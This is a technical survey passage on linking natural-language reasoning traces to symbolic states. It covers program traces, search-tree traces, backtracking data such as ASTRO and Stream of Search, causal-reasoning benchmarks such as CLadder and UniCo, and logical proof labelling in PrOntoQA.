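All of these pipelines need a program that solves the problem, so they exclude a lot of ordinary reasoning. For example, judging whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible requires knowing that Cazorla plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to other sports. No short Python function could supply this knowledge for every athlete.

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, keep the form of a program trace and let the language model supply the contents. Their method, Program Trace Prompting, describes a set of functions to the model, with a comment and the types of the inputs and outputs for each, but no code. The prompt also contains a few example traces. Given a new question, the model writes a trace in the same format:

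```
sport_for("Santi Cazorla")       → "soccer"
sport_for("scored a touchdown")  → "NFL football and rugby"
consistent_sports("soccer", "NFL football and rugby")  → False
```

To make the examples, Cohen and Cohen wrote a small program for each task that works only on the questions in the prompt. In one, `sport_for` looks up the answer in a short dictionary. No general program produces a new trace, so nothing outside the model determines the right output of a step.

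A Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic was about as accurate with program traces as with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, averaging 86.4 percent and 85.5 percent respectively across the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. With traces, it did significantly worse on two tasks and significantly better on three. Many smaller models did worse with the traces. The traces were also easy to parse. The Claude model never invented a function name, and more than 99 percent of its calls were well formed.

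### Errors that belong to no single step

Because the inputs and outputs of each step are explicit, a reader can look for the place where a trace goes wrong. If the model writes that Santi Cazorla plays rugby, the error is local to that call to `sport_for`. But the first two calls can be correct and the third can go like this:

```
consistent_sports("rugby", "NFL football and rugby")  → True
```

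The output is correct for these inputs, but the first input should have been "soccer", which the model had written two lines earlier. Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error because each step is correct on its own and the mistake is in how the steps connect. The most common non-local errors were values copied from the wrong place. The category also includes traces that use the wrong sequence of steps, as if the model had inferred the wrong algorithm from the examples.

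The two researchers took 30 questions per task and inspected every trace that ended in a wrong answer. Of all the traces, 9.1 percent had a local error and 2.6 percent had a non-local one, so non-local errors accounted for 22 percent of the failures. The sample is small, since the rates for individual tasks add up to only 18 non-local errors in 690 traces. Of those 18, 15 came from three tasks: closing nested brackets, naming geometric shapes from drawing commands, and recognising formal fallacies.

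The annotators also assigned the non-local label by elimination. They marked the first clearly wrong step and called the error non-local if they found none, so a local error they overlooked would have been counted as non-local.

Non-local errors seem to depend on how predictable the sequence of steps is. Cohen and Cohen removed the inputs and outputs from each trace and measured the entropy of the remaining sequences of function names. Across tasks, the rate of non-local errors had a correlation of 0.51 with this entropy and only 0.04 with the number of steps. The model is therefore more likely to connect steps wrongly when each question needs a different plan than when every question follows the same plan, even a long one.

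This matters for any hybrid trace whose labels describe one step at a time. A checker that tests whether each output fits the stated inputs would pass all three steps of the faulty trace. To find the error, it would also have to record where each input came from. In the pencil problem, it would have to check both that 12 − 5 is 7 and that the 12 is the result of the multiplication.

### Running one step alone

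A function call looks as if its output depends only on its inputs. When a language model writes the trace, that need not be true, because the model can draw on everything earlier in its text. Let step $i$ use function $f_i$ with input $x_i$ and give output $y_i$, and let $h_i$ stand for all the earlier steps. Cohen and Cohen call the step modular if

$$P(y_i \mid f_i, x_i) = P(y_i \mid f_i, x_i, h_i),$$

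which means that the earlier steps make no difference once the function and its inputs are known.

The same prompt can run a single step if the researcher enters one call, such as `sport_for("scored a touchdown")`, instead of a full question. For 16 kinds of step, a Python program could easily compute the correct output to check the model's answers. The model got 91.0 percent right when it ran the steps alone and 97.5 percent right when the same steps occurred inside a full trace. Part of the difference may come from the unusual prompt, since the model sometimes continued past the requested step. But accuracy was lower alone for ten of the 16 kinds and higher for none, so the surrounding text was probably helping.

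A step's declared inputs can be misleading about what information the model uses. Cohen and Cohen removed the first input of `consistent_sports`, so the function had to compare two sports after receiving only one. Accuracy on the whole task went from 97.4 to 98.4 percent, a difference well within chance. The model was evidently reading the missing sport from earlier in the trace.

They then ran the broken step alone, put its output into the trace, and let the model continue from there. The isolated output agreed with the original only 56.8 percent of the time, but final accuracy was 97.4 percent. In many cases the model had called `consistent_sports` again, this time with the rest of the trace available, and used the second result. The only visible sign was that average trace length rose slightly, from 4.30 to 4.65 steps.

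For this reason, their general test measures more than the final answer. It replaces a step's output with the result of running the step alone, lets the model finish the trace, and checks whether accuracy, the number of steps or the sequence of function names has changed. Cutting and continuing the trace can itself cause changes, so a control run does this without replacing the step's output.

On 12 language tasks, 3 of 25 steps showed a significant change, though one of those was in doubt after the control run. On the algorithmic tasks, a step that evaluates negations was non-modular, another probably was, and three were unclear. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of these tests, so a researcher who looked only at final answers would have missed these effects. Cohen and Cohen point out that a step that passes may also be non-modular, because a larger sample might reveal a difference.

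### Auditing a model trained on typed steps

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such traces without examples in the prompt. They used Program Trace Prompting to collect traces from Claude models, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and well-formed traces.

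The main test was MedCalcBenchV2, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. Some scores come from a formula, and others from a list of rules that each add points. The trained model correctly answered 83.6 percent of the formula questions and 43.2 percent of the rule questions. A version trained in the same two stages on ordinary chains of thought got 75.9 and 38.4 percent. The format may not explain the whole difference, because much of the fine-tuning text for the two versions came from different sources. Their averages over all ten benchmarks were nearly equal, at 59.9 and 59.1.

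The purpose of the format was to make errors easy to find. Leng and colleagues loaded each trace into a table with one row per step and wrote short queries, which they call audits, to look for specific faults. For example, the first step of a rule question lists the rules that apply. If it lists six rules but the trace has only five steps that evaluate a rule, the model has skipped one. The next table gives the most informative results.

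| Question type | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Patient data retrieved for every rule | 13.4% | 22% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule questions, failing an audit is a warning sign because it roughly halves the chance of a correct answer. Passing one is much weaker evidence, because more than half of the traces that passed each of these audits still had the wrong answer. Most of the audits check only the structure of the trace, so a trace can pass one by evaluating all six rules, even if the model misreads the patient's notes for every rule.

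The most puzzling result comes from the arithmetic audit on the formula questions. Python's results differed from the model's written arithmetic in about half of the traces, and this made no difference to accuracy. One possible reason is that the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so an audit could fail on a rounding error that the scoring ignores. Another is that some answers did not come from the arithmetic written beside them, but the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

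Writing audits by hand requires knowledge of each task. Leng and colleagues therefore also built statistical models of which patterns of steps are common, and they report that unusual patterns can help identify probable errors. This kind of audit needs no list of rules, but it measures whether a trace is typical, so a mistake the model makes often would also look typical.

### What each design can check

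Running real code establishes whether each step is valid for the program, but not whether the program solves the problem in the text. Jung and colleagues used problem statements generated by a language model that had read the code. MIMIC starts from solutions that passed a competition's tests, but a language model then writes the story and inserts new numbers into it. If the number in the story is 40 but the program receives 14, the log will be an accurate record of a different problem.

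These pipelines also do not verify the sentences, because checking that the text agrees with the state requires a separate audit. Of the three data sets, only Jung and colleagues' has a reported audit of the rewritten text.

Each line of a typed trace is both the text and the state, so the two cannot disagree. A program can check function names, types, missing steps and miscopied values without interpreting any prose. But the language model itself produces the states, so a parser can confirm that `sport_for` returned a string and that the next step used it, but not that Santi Cazorla plays soccer. The declared inputs also may not be what the model used, as the broken `consistent_sports` step showed.

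Cohen and Cohen could compute 16 types of step in Python. These steps allow both kinds of check because they have explicit inputs and outputs and a correct answer that does not depend on the model. Most are operations such as swapping two objects or sorting a list, so the steps with the most reliable labels also need the least language.

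## How is language tied to a search tree?

A program's log follows a single line of computation, but many problems require trying several options and abandoning most of them. A search procedure arranges the options as a tree. Each node is a symbolic state, each branch is a move that the rules allow, and a dead end is a node from which no move leads anywhere useful. Language models read and write text in one direction, so researchers flatten the tree into a sequence of lines that record the nodes the search opens, the nodes it finishes with, the dead ends and the returns to earlier nodes. A verbaliser then has to describe the move from one branch to another, which an ordinary worked solution doesn't contain, and it is tempting to add a reason for that move.

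### A\* traces

A\* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding a shortest path. It keeps a frontier of nodes that it has discovered but not yet explored, and repeatedly takes the node $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = c(n) + h(n),$$

where $c(n)$ is the cost of reaching the node from the start and $h(n)$, the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, logged this process for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A `create` line means that A\* added a node to the frontier, and a `close` line means that it moved the node to the set of explored ones. Here are four lines from the trace of a small maze, with explanations added:

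```
close  0 1  c1 c2     explore cell (0, 1): 1 step from the start, about 2 to go
create 0 0  c2 c1     discover cell (0, 0): 2 steps from the start, about 1 to go
create 1 1  c2 c1     discover cell (1, 1): 2 steps from the start, about 1 to go
close  0 0  c2 c1     explore cell (0, 0)
```

These traces are purely symbolic. No line marks when the search returns to an earlier branch, so a reader has to infer it when the next closed cell does not follow from the last one. A program can still check every line, because the trace includes the two numbers that decide which node comes next.

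Those numbers also limit what a verbaliser can truthfully write. It could write "Explore (0, 0) because no other cell has a lower total", but not "because it looks closer to the goal", since both cells have the same estimate and the same total of 3. A\* chose between them with a tie-breaking rule. In one version of the data, Lehnert and colleagues broke ties at random, so there was no reason for choosing one over the other.

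A trace can also keep this format without being a record of A\*. After training a model on the logs, Lehnert and colleagues fine-tuned it on traces it had written, keeping only those that were shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan. These criteria do not test the `create` and `close` lines. The fine-tuned model solved 93.7 percent of new Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8 percent fewer search steps than their A\* program, and they report that it no longer imitates A\*.

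### The Stream of Search format

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a format with more words for Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each line follows a fixed pattern, such as "Exploring Operation" followed by a calculation, or "Moving to Node" followed by a label. The labels give positions in the tree (#0 is the root and #0,1 is its second child), so returns to earlier nodes are explicit.

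Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 traces with 12 search strategies. Only 57 percent reached the target, but a model trained on all the traces solved 51.3 percent of new problems, while one trained only on correct paths solved 25.7 percent. The first model made an average of 2.2 arithmetic errors per trace. A problem counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in its trace, so the trace can still have invalid steps on other branches.

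The format deliberately leaves out the heuristic, the node values and the pruning of unpromising branches. Gandhi and colleagues expected a model to develop its own versions of these and improve them with training. But without them, the trace doesn't show the reasons for the search's choices.

An example in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which uses the same format, shows how this can mislead a verbaliser. The task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. After computing 2 × 5 = 10, the search has 3 and 10 left. The trace lists 13 and 7 as the results, then returns. It omits 3 × 10 = 30 because 30 is 20 away from the target, beyond the pruning limit of 10. If a verbaliser wrote "3 and 10 can only make 13 or 7", the sentence would be false even though it matched every line of the trace.

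### Reaching 26 from 3, 5 and 7

Consider a simple search with no heuristic. It takes its opening moves from a fixed list, in which 5 + 7 comes first and 3 × 7 second. When two numbers remain, it adds, multiplies, subtracts and divides them in that order. A shortened trace looks like this:

```
Current State: 26:[3, 5, 7]
Exploring Operation: 5+7=12     Node #0,0: [3, 12]
    12+3=15    No Solution
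    12*3=36    No Solution
    12-3=9     No Solution
    12/3=4     No Solution
Moving to Node #0
Exploring Operation: 3*7=21     Node #0,1: [5, 21]
    21+5=26    Goal Reached
```

A careful verbaliser could write:

> Add 5 and 7 to get 12. Combining 12 with the 3 gives 15, 36, 9 or 4, none of which is 26. Go back to the original numbers. Multiply 3 by 7 to get 21, then add 5 to get 26.

This text includes a reason for going back, and it is the real one. The search left the node because every move from it had failed. A verbaliser aiming for more natural prose might replace the second and third sentences with this:

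> 36 is too big, so try a smaller product.

The arithmetic is correct, since 36 is bigger than 26 and the next product, 21, is smaller than 36. A checker that looked only at the arithmetic would pass the sentence. But the word "so" gives the wrong reason for the next step, because the search tried 3 × 7 next as the second item on its list. It tested only whether each result equalled 26, not whether it was too big or too small. Three of the four results were too small.

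We can confirm this by re-running the search with a different target. If the target is 40, 36 is too small, so under the stated reason the search should try a larger product. But it still gets the same four results, goes back, and tries 3 × 7. The size of 36 therefore made no difference to the search, although a model trained on many such sentences might learn to use it.

A different search could have a real reason to prefer 3 × 7. One of Gandhi and colleagues' heuristics measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target $T$:

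$$h = \left|T - \sum_i n_i\right|.$$

After 5 + 7, the numbers left are 3 and 12, so $h = |26 - 15| = 11$. After 3 × 7, they are 5 and 21, so $h = 0$. A search that ranked its moves by $h$ would try 3 × 7 first and not need to go back. The explanation "Start with 3 × 7, because 21 and 5 add up to 26" would then be true, but a checker could confirm it only if the log included the values of $h$.

Editing a trace can remove the reason for a choice. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes replacing a node in a Countdown trace with a chosen subgoal, changing the operation and numbers to match, and having the model continue from there. Each calculation can still be valid after the edit, but the original search did not choose that node, so any sentence explaining why the search chose it would be invented.

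### Why search over sentences?

The rules of Countdown make it possible to list every move. Nobody can do that for a hard mathematics problem, so a language model has to propose the steps.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that models need training on this kind of search because published solutions leave out most of the work behind them. Its example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line rotates around one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no specialist knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that do not solve it. The written solution mentions none of these attempts, and its first step makes little sense to a reader who does not know how the proof ends.

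They describe the process behind such a solution as

$$x \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow z_K \rightarrow (u_1, \dots, u_n, a),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the written steps, $a$ is the answer, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the thoughts that nobody wrote down. They call this hidden sequence the Meta Chain-of-Thought. Their proposal is to train models to write it out, first on linearised search traces and then with reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that there is usually no record of the $z$'s. A search algorithm can supply failed attempts, but these need not resemble the failures that led a person to the proof.

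Moving from numbers to sentences changes what a program can check.

| | Countdown tree | Tree of model-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A node contains | The numbers left | A piece of reasoning |
| Moves come from | The rules of arithmetic | A language model's samples |
| Is the step valid? | A program can check | Usually needs a judge |
| Does the return go to an earlier node? | A program can check | A program can check, given the tree |
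| Is the result right? | Compare with the target | Compare with a known answer |

### Joining failed and successful paths

Researchers often build these trees with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on promising branches. It picks a node that has scored well or has few visits, and a model writes several possible next steps. The model then completes the solution from there, and the score of the final answer updates the value of every node on the path.

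*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to questions about images. Each node pairs a sentence with the coordinates of a point in the image. This resembles a hybrid trace, but the search scores only the final answers and does not check whether the sentence is true of the point. The researchers produced about 30,000 traces of two kinds from 1,500 prompts. Direct chains follow a successful path from start to finish, while corrected chains follow a failed path, insert a phrase such as "wait, that seems off", and continue along a successful one.

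The teacher model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, never backtracked when Sarch and colleagues used ordinary prompts. The expression of doubt in a corrected chain therefore marks where two paths in the search tree meet, and there is little reason to think the teacher noticed a problem there.

### ASTRO

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, a project from Meta, built longer traces of this kind for competition mathematics. At each node, Llama 3.3 70B proposed eight next steps and completed the solution 16 times from each. The step's initial score was the average

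$$R = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} V(y_j),$$

where $V(y_j)$ scores completion $y_j$ against the known answer.

From each finished tree, Kim and colleagues sampled one correct solution and up to two wrong ones with different answers. The trace follows a wrong solution to its end, goes back to the last step it shares with the next solution, and continues until it reaches the correct answer. They describe the trace as part of the history of the search, but their published algorithm samples the solutions without using the order in which the search found them. A trace can therefore show a wrong answer being abandoned for the correct one even when the search found the correct one first.

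The same Llama model then rewrote the steps as continuous prose. Wherever the search went back, the pipeline inserted a fixed passage beginning "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", and the model added a sentence about going back or starting again. The pipeline also inserted the same question between some high-scoring steps and after the final answer, followed by "Our solution seems to be correct so far." Kim and colleagues wanted the trained model to decide whether its work was correct only after reflecting on it.

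The doubt is not aligned with the tree, because the same words come before both returns and reassurances. The verdict that follows is tied to the tree through the answer key. The trace presents this verdict as self-assessment, but the trained model will not have the answer key when it solves a new problem.

The traces also do not show where the mistakes are. They return to the last shared step, and the error could be anywhere after it. Kim and colleagues checked the reasoning in the correct solutions by asking Llama to judge each one eight times and keeping only those it approved every time. They did not check the wrong solutions this way, and they ran the check before the rewriting.

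To test whether the backtracking helped, Kim and colleagues trained a second model on direct solutions from the same trees. Both models started from Llama 3.1 70B and went through the same stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved.

| | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Direct solutions | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
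| Solutions with backtracking | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

Backtracking helped on all three tests, but most of the improvement also occurred without it. The advantage shrank when each model answered eight times and its most common answer counted, from 3.9 points to 1.0 on AMC and from 2.9 to 1.7 on AIME. Kim and colleagues also found that versions of the model that backtracked more scored higher, with correlations above 0.8. This is weak evidence that backtracking caused the higher scores, because both increased during training.

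### When does training on backtracking help?

Traces with backtracking are long, so a fair comparison should account for the extra computation. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison on Countdown and Sudoku in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch on purely symbolic traces, so their results are only indirect evidence about traces written in prose.

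For each game, a backtracking model learned from full search traces, including the dead ends, and a direct model learned only from the correct paths. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace, while the direct model wrote many short solutions and succeeded if any of them was correct. With equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

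The Countdown result seems to contradict that of Gandhi and colleagues, but the two studies compared the models differently. Gandhi and colleagues gave each model a single attempt, and their search-trained model solved twice as many problems as the one trained on correct paths. However, a single search trace contains many attempts at the puzzle. Qin and colleagues let the direct model use the same amount of computation as the search model on separate attempts.

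They identify two ways in which the traces did harm. First, the backtracking model copied the search's inefficiencies. The program that generated its Countdown data solved only 57 percent of the puzzles, and enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its performance. The direct model had no search to copy, and larger versions of it did better.

Second, the traces made the model write out steps that it could compute without writing them down. Qin and colleagues trained another version on traces that skipped the last step of each search path. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. In their appendix, they describe the problems it solved as a superset of the original's, but the accompanying table lists 19 that only the original solved. Still, the overall gain suggests that the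 model can compute a step that its trace leaves out.

Sudoku has much deeper search trees than Countdown. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, while the hard Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test whether depth mattered, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles into one, which narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku board, which reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

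After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 percent of the Countdown problems, compared with 57 percent for the search it had learned from, and its search paths became less like the original ones. Reinforcement learning also made the direct model much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so extra ones helped less.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the models on Countdown and Sudoku favours the direct model in one respect. Making many attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct one, which a program can do easily for these puzzles but not for problems whose answers are hard to verify. They leave such problems to future work.

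## How is language tied to a causal graph or a logical proof?

A verbaliser for a program or a search procedure mostly has to get the values and their order right. A causal graph or a proof also records how facts depend on each other, which everyday language expresses with small words such as "if", "among" and "all". A paraphrase can therefore keep every number and still change the correct answer.

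### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one that sets its value from its direct causes and from random factors outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. We can ask how often $Y$ occurs among the cases where $X$ happened to occur, written $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$. We can also ask how often $Y$ would occur if someone made $X$ occur in every case, written $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$. To compute the second probability, we replace the rule for $X$ with the constant 1 and leave the other rules unchanged. The two probabilities can differ if a third variable, called a confounder, influences both $X$ and $Y$.

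Suppose half the patients with a disease have a mild form ($Z=1$) and half have a severe form ($Z=0$). Patients with the mild form are more likely to take a certain drug ($X=1$) and, if they take it, more likely to recover ($Y=1$):

$$P(Z=1)=0.5, \quad P(X=1 \mid Z=1)=0.8, \quad P(X=1 \mid Z=0)=0.2,$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, Z=1)=0.9, \quad P(Y=1 \mid X=1, Z=0)=0.5.$$

Out of 1,000 patients, 400 with the mild form and 100 with the severe form take the drug. Of those who take it, 360 of the mild cases and 50 of the severe ones recover, a recovery rate of 82 percent. If doctors gave the drug to all 1,000 patients, 450 of the mild cases and 250 of the severe ones would recover, a rate of 70 percent. The drug works equally well in both calculations, but the first rate is higher because most of the patients who chose to take it had the mild form.

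The symbolic states for the two questions are as follows.

```
Query:  P(Y=1 | X=1)
s1:     P(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.8
s2:     0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Query:  P(Y=1 | do(X=1))
s1:     P(Z=1) = 0.5
s2:     0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
```

The answer to "Among those who took the drug, how many recovered?" is 0.82, while the answer to "If everyone were given the drug, how many would recover?" is 0.70. If a verbaliser swaps these phrases, the recorded answer becomes wrong, even though every probability in the text still matches the model. A vaguer question such as "How likely is recovery with the drug?" could mean either.

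The reasoning steps have the same problem. "Four in five people on the drug have the mild form" is true of the patients we observed but would be false if everyone took it. A checker has to work out which situation a sentence describes, and the only clue may be a word like "would".

### CLadder

CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to tie questions like these to a formal model, and it is still widely used. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each example combines a causal graph of binary variables, a query, a causal engine that computes a yes-or-no answer, and a template that puts the graph and query into English. Templates also produce an explanation of each answer, with a list of the variables and arrows, the query in symbols, and the filled-in formula. The queries cover the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation: association (what we observe),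 intervention (what would happen if we acted) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a given case had something been different).

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that a model often doesn't need the graph to get the answers right, even though an engine computes every answer from it. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it, and the presence of words like "increase". The classifier got 87 percent of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 81.4 percent without extended reasoning and 94.7 percent with a medium amount.

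Some of the patterns come from the templates. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give the probability of an outcome with and without the treatment, so comparing these two numbers is enough to answer them. For questions about collider bias, a misleading correlation that can appear when we select cases by a common effect of two causes, the answer depends only on whether the question is phrased as "does X affect Y" or "does X not affect Y". The text also gives a correlation, but the code never uses it to determine the answer, so any reasoning step that cites this number would describe something the generator did not do.

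When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of the graph, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the data in their training sets. That is plausible, but a model that had never seen CLadder could produce the same result, because it could answer yes or no by comparing the two remaining probabilities. The models also scored 11 to 21 points above chance when Clarke and colleagues deleted probabilities that are necessary for the answer. This is harder to explain, though background knowledge about the stories may account for some of it. Whatever the explanation, a correct answer to a CLadder question is weak evidence that a model used the graph.

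### Letting a language model choose the story

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, kept the formal generator but replaced the fixed stories. Their framework, UniCo, samples a graph with 3 to 10 binary variables, fills in the probabilities, picks one of 18 query types, and computes the answer exactly. After that, GPT-5.4-mini receives a passage from the news, Wikipedia or a collection of narratives, and gives each variable a real-world meaning that fits the passage. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrites the problem as a story, with instructions to include every causal relation and probability and to keep words such as "force" where they mark an intervention. UniCo also presents problems in symbols and as Python code, and about 30 percent of its 79,924 examples are stories.

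An automatic check rejects stories that contain leftover symbols or do not reproduce the numbers accurately enough. The published pipeline does not check whether the causal relations can be recovered from the story. Dai and colleagues inspected 50 random questions by hand and found no missing information, ambiguous wording or wrong answers. In 50 questions from CLadder, they found two that lacked necessary information, five that were ambiguous and one that had the wrong answer. Finding no errors in 50 questions is still compatible with an error rate of about 5 percent, and if that sample covered all three formats, it probably contained only about 15 stories.

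One of the paper's examples contains an error. In a story about a dispute between a bishop and the government of Argentina, the probability that the government removes the bishop from his post during quiet times should be 40 percent if he stays silent and 80 percent if he repeats his remarks. The story gives 40 percent "regardless of whether he doubles down or not", then gives 80 percent if he does in the next sentence. The story includes every number from the table, so a check on the numbers alone would miss the contradiction.

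The story also includes reasons that are not in the causal model. During a serious conflict, the government is less likely to act if the bishop repeats his remarks. The causal model contains this lower probability, but the story adds an explanation for it, "a desire not to pour fuel on an already volatile fire". This makes the story more natural, but a language model that cited the government's caution in its reasoning would be relying on text that isn't aligned with the causal model.

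UniCo also limits the number of questions that Dai and colleagues call "causally naive", meaning that a calculation from a lower level of the ladder gives the right answer. The drug question would be naive if patients with mild and severe disease were equally likely to take the drug, because observing and intervening would then both give 70 percent. With unrestricted sampling, 57.9 percent of the intervention and counterfactual questions were naive, and rejecting some of them reduced the share to 37.9 percent. The lower-level shortcut seems to make questions easier, since Qwen3-8B answered 29.3 percent of the naive questions correctly and 17.1 percent of the others.

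The next table shows the percentage scores of three small models before and after training on UniCo.

| Model | UniCo test questions | Seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 → 51.2 | 58.4 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 → 53.0 | 59.6 → 68.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 24.4 → 38.2 | 56.8 → 62.0 |

Variety in the wording appears to matter. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 35.4 percent of the symbolic questions but only 19.8 percent of the stories and 16.1 percent of the code questions, although the underlying causal structures came from the same distribution. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a single format, its score rose by an average of 20.4 points on that format and 7.6 points on the others. They also trained the same model on CDCR, a data set that other researchers made from CLadder questions. Its CLadder score rose from 71.2 to 82.0, but its score on another causal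 benchmark, CaLM, fell from 59.3 to 46.3. This is consistent with CLadder teaching patterns that do not apply elsewhere.

In UniCo, however, a program guarantees only the formal question and its answer. Other language models wrote the reasoning in the training examples. Dai and colleagues sampled six responses to each question and chose one with the correct final answer, or any response if all six were wrong. No program checked the reasoning steps, so these examples are not full hybrid traces.

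Dai and colleagues nevertheless report that training on UniCo makes reasoning more faithful. Their test inserts altered reasoning and has a language model judge whether the rest of the response is consistent and whether the insertion changed the reasoning or the answer. Across three models and three subjects, the score rose by an average of 20.2 points. More than half of this gain came from the two Qwen models on medical questions, where Qwen3-4B went from 31.2 to 94.6 percent. The test is related to causal reliance because it intervenes on the text. But the other training sets in the comparison were also about causation, so it is unclear whether the causal content produced the gain or training on other kinds of worked solutions would have had a similar effect.

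### Stories that contradict background knowledge

With a realistic story, a model can also answer from what it learned about the subject in training. CLadder's questions start with an instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world, but *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may not follow it.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested this by writing stories that contradict common sense. One of them follows this chain:

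```
stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function
```

In the story, a woman's demanding job costs her sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her good mood sharpens her thinking. The correct answer to "Does the stressful job lead to increased happiness?" is therefore yes.

Language models wrote the roughly 2,500 stories from such chains. Researchers who had not seen the chains then tried to reconstruct them from the text alone, and succeeded for 98 percent of a sample of 100 stories. This is better evidence that the text matches the state than a check on numbers would be, because the readers had to recover the causal relations.

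GPT-4o did well when a story matched its background knowledge and poorly when it did not. It also did worse when a story mentioned effects before their causes, even though the text stated each causal link. Neither asking for a chain of thought nor giving worked examples fixed these problems, and longer stories made them worse.

Extracting the graph helped much more. Yamin and colleagues had the model write out the whole causal graph, then read the answer from it without asking the model again. Accuracy on the contradictory stories rose to about the level of the ordinary ones, and the order of events no longer mattered. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model both the graph and a story told in reverse order. The model had written a largely correct symbolic state but apparently did not rely on it when the story was also available.

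Newer models may be less easily misled by questions that contradict common sense. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 95.2 percent of such questions in CLadder, compared with 94.1 percent of those with nonsense words. This is only partly reassuring, because CLadder's shortcuts work whether or not the story makes sense.

UniCo largely avoids contradictions by instructing the model to choose meanings that make the probabilities plausible. But a model may then be able to guess the direction of an effect from the story without using the graph, and if the story fits the graph, we cannot easily tell which one the model used. Using nonsense words avoids both problems but removes the natural language that was the reason for telling a story.

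### Parsing sentences back into logic

The generator for PrOntoQA, the data set whose sentences a parser can turn back into formulas, makes a small hierarchy of categories and builds a proof by repeatedly applying one rule, modus ponens:

$$\forall x\,(\text{cat}(x) \rightarrow \text{carnivore}(x)), \quad \text{cat}(\text{fae}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{carnivore}(\text{fae}).$$

Saparov and He parsed models' chains of thought and labelled each step in three ways. A step is *valid* if it follows from what came before, *atomic* if it takes exactly one application of a rule, and *misleading* if it starts from the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it.

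Suppose Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| From "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" | Valid, atomic and correct |
| From "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" | Valid but not atomic |
| From "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" | Valid and atomic, but misleading |
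| From the two general rules to "Cats are mammals" | Valid only with an additional rule |
| From "Cats are carnivores" to "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid |

A misleading step, such as "Fae is a mammal", is true and follows from the premises but does not help answer this question. If the question were whether Fae is warm-blooded, the same step could be part of the correct proof, so the label "misleading" depends on the goal as well as the step.

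These labels showed that InstructGPT and GPT-3 usually wrote valid individual steps, but when several valid steps were available, they sometimes chose a misleading one and never finished the proof. Final answers alone would not have explained these failures. The failures were much less common when the categories matched the real world, which suggests that background knowledge helped the models choose.

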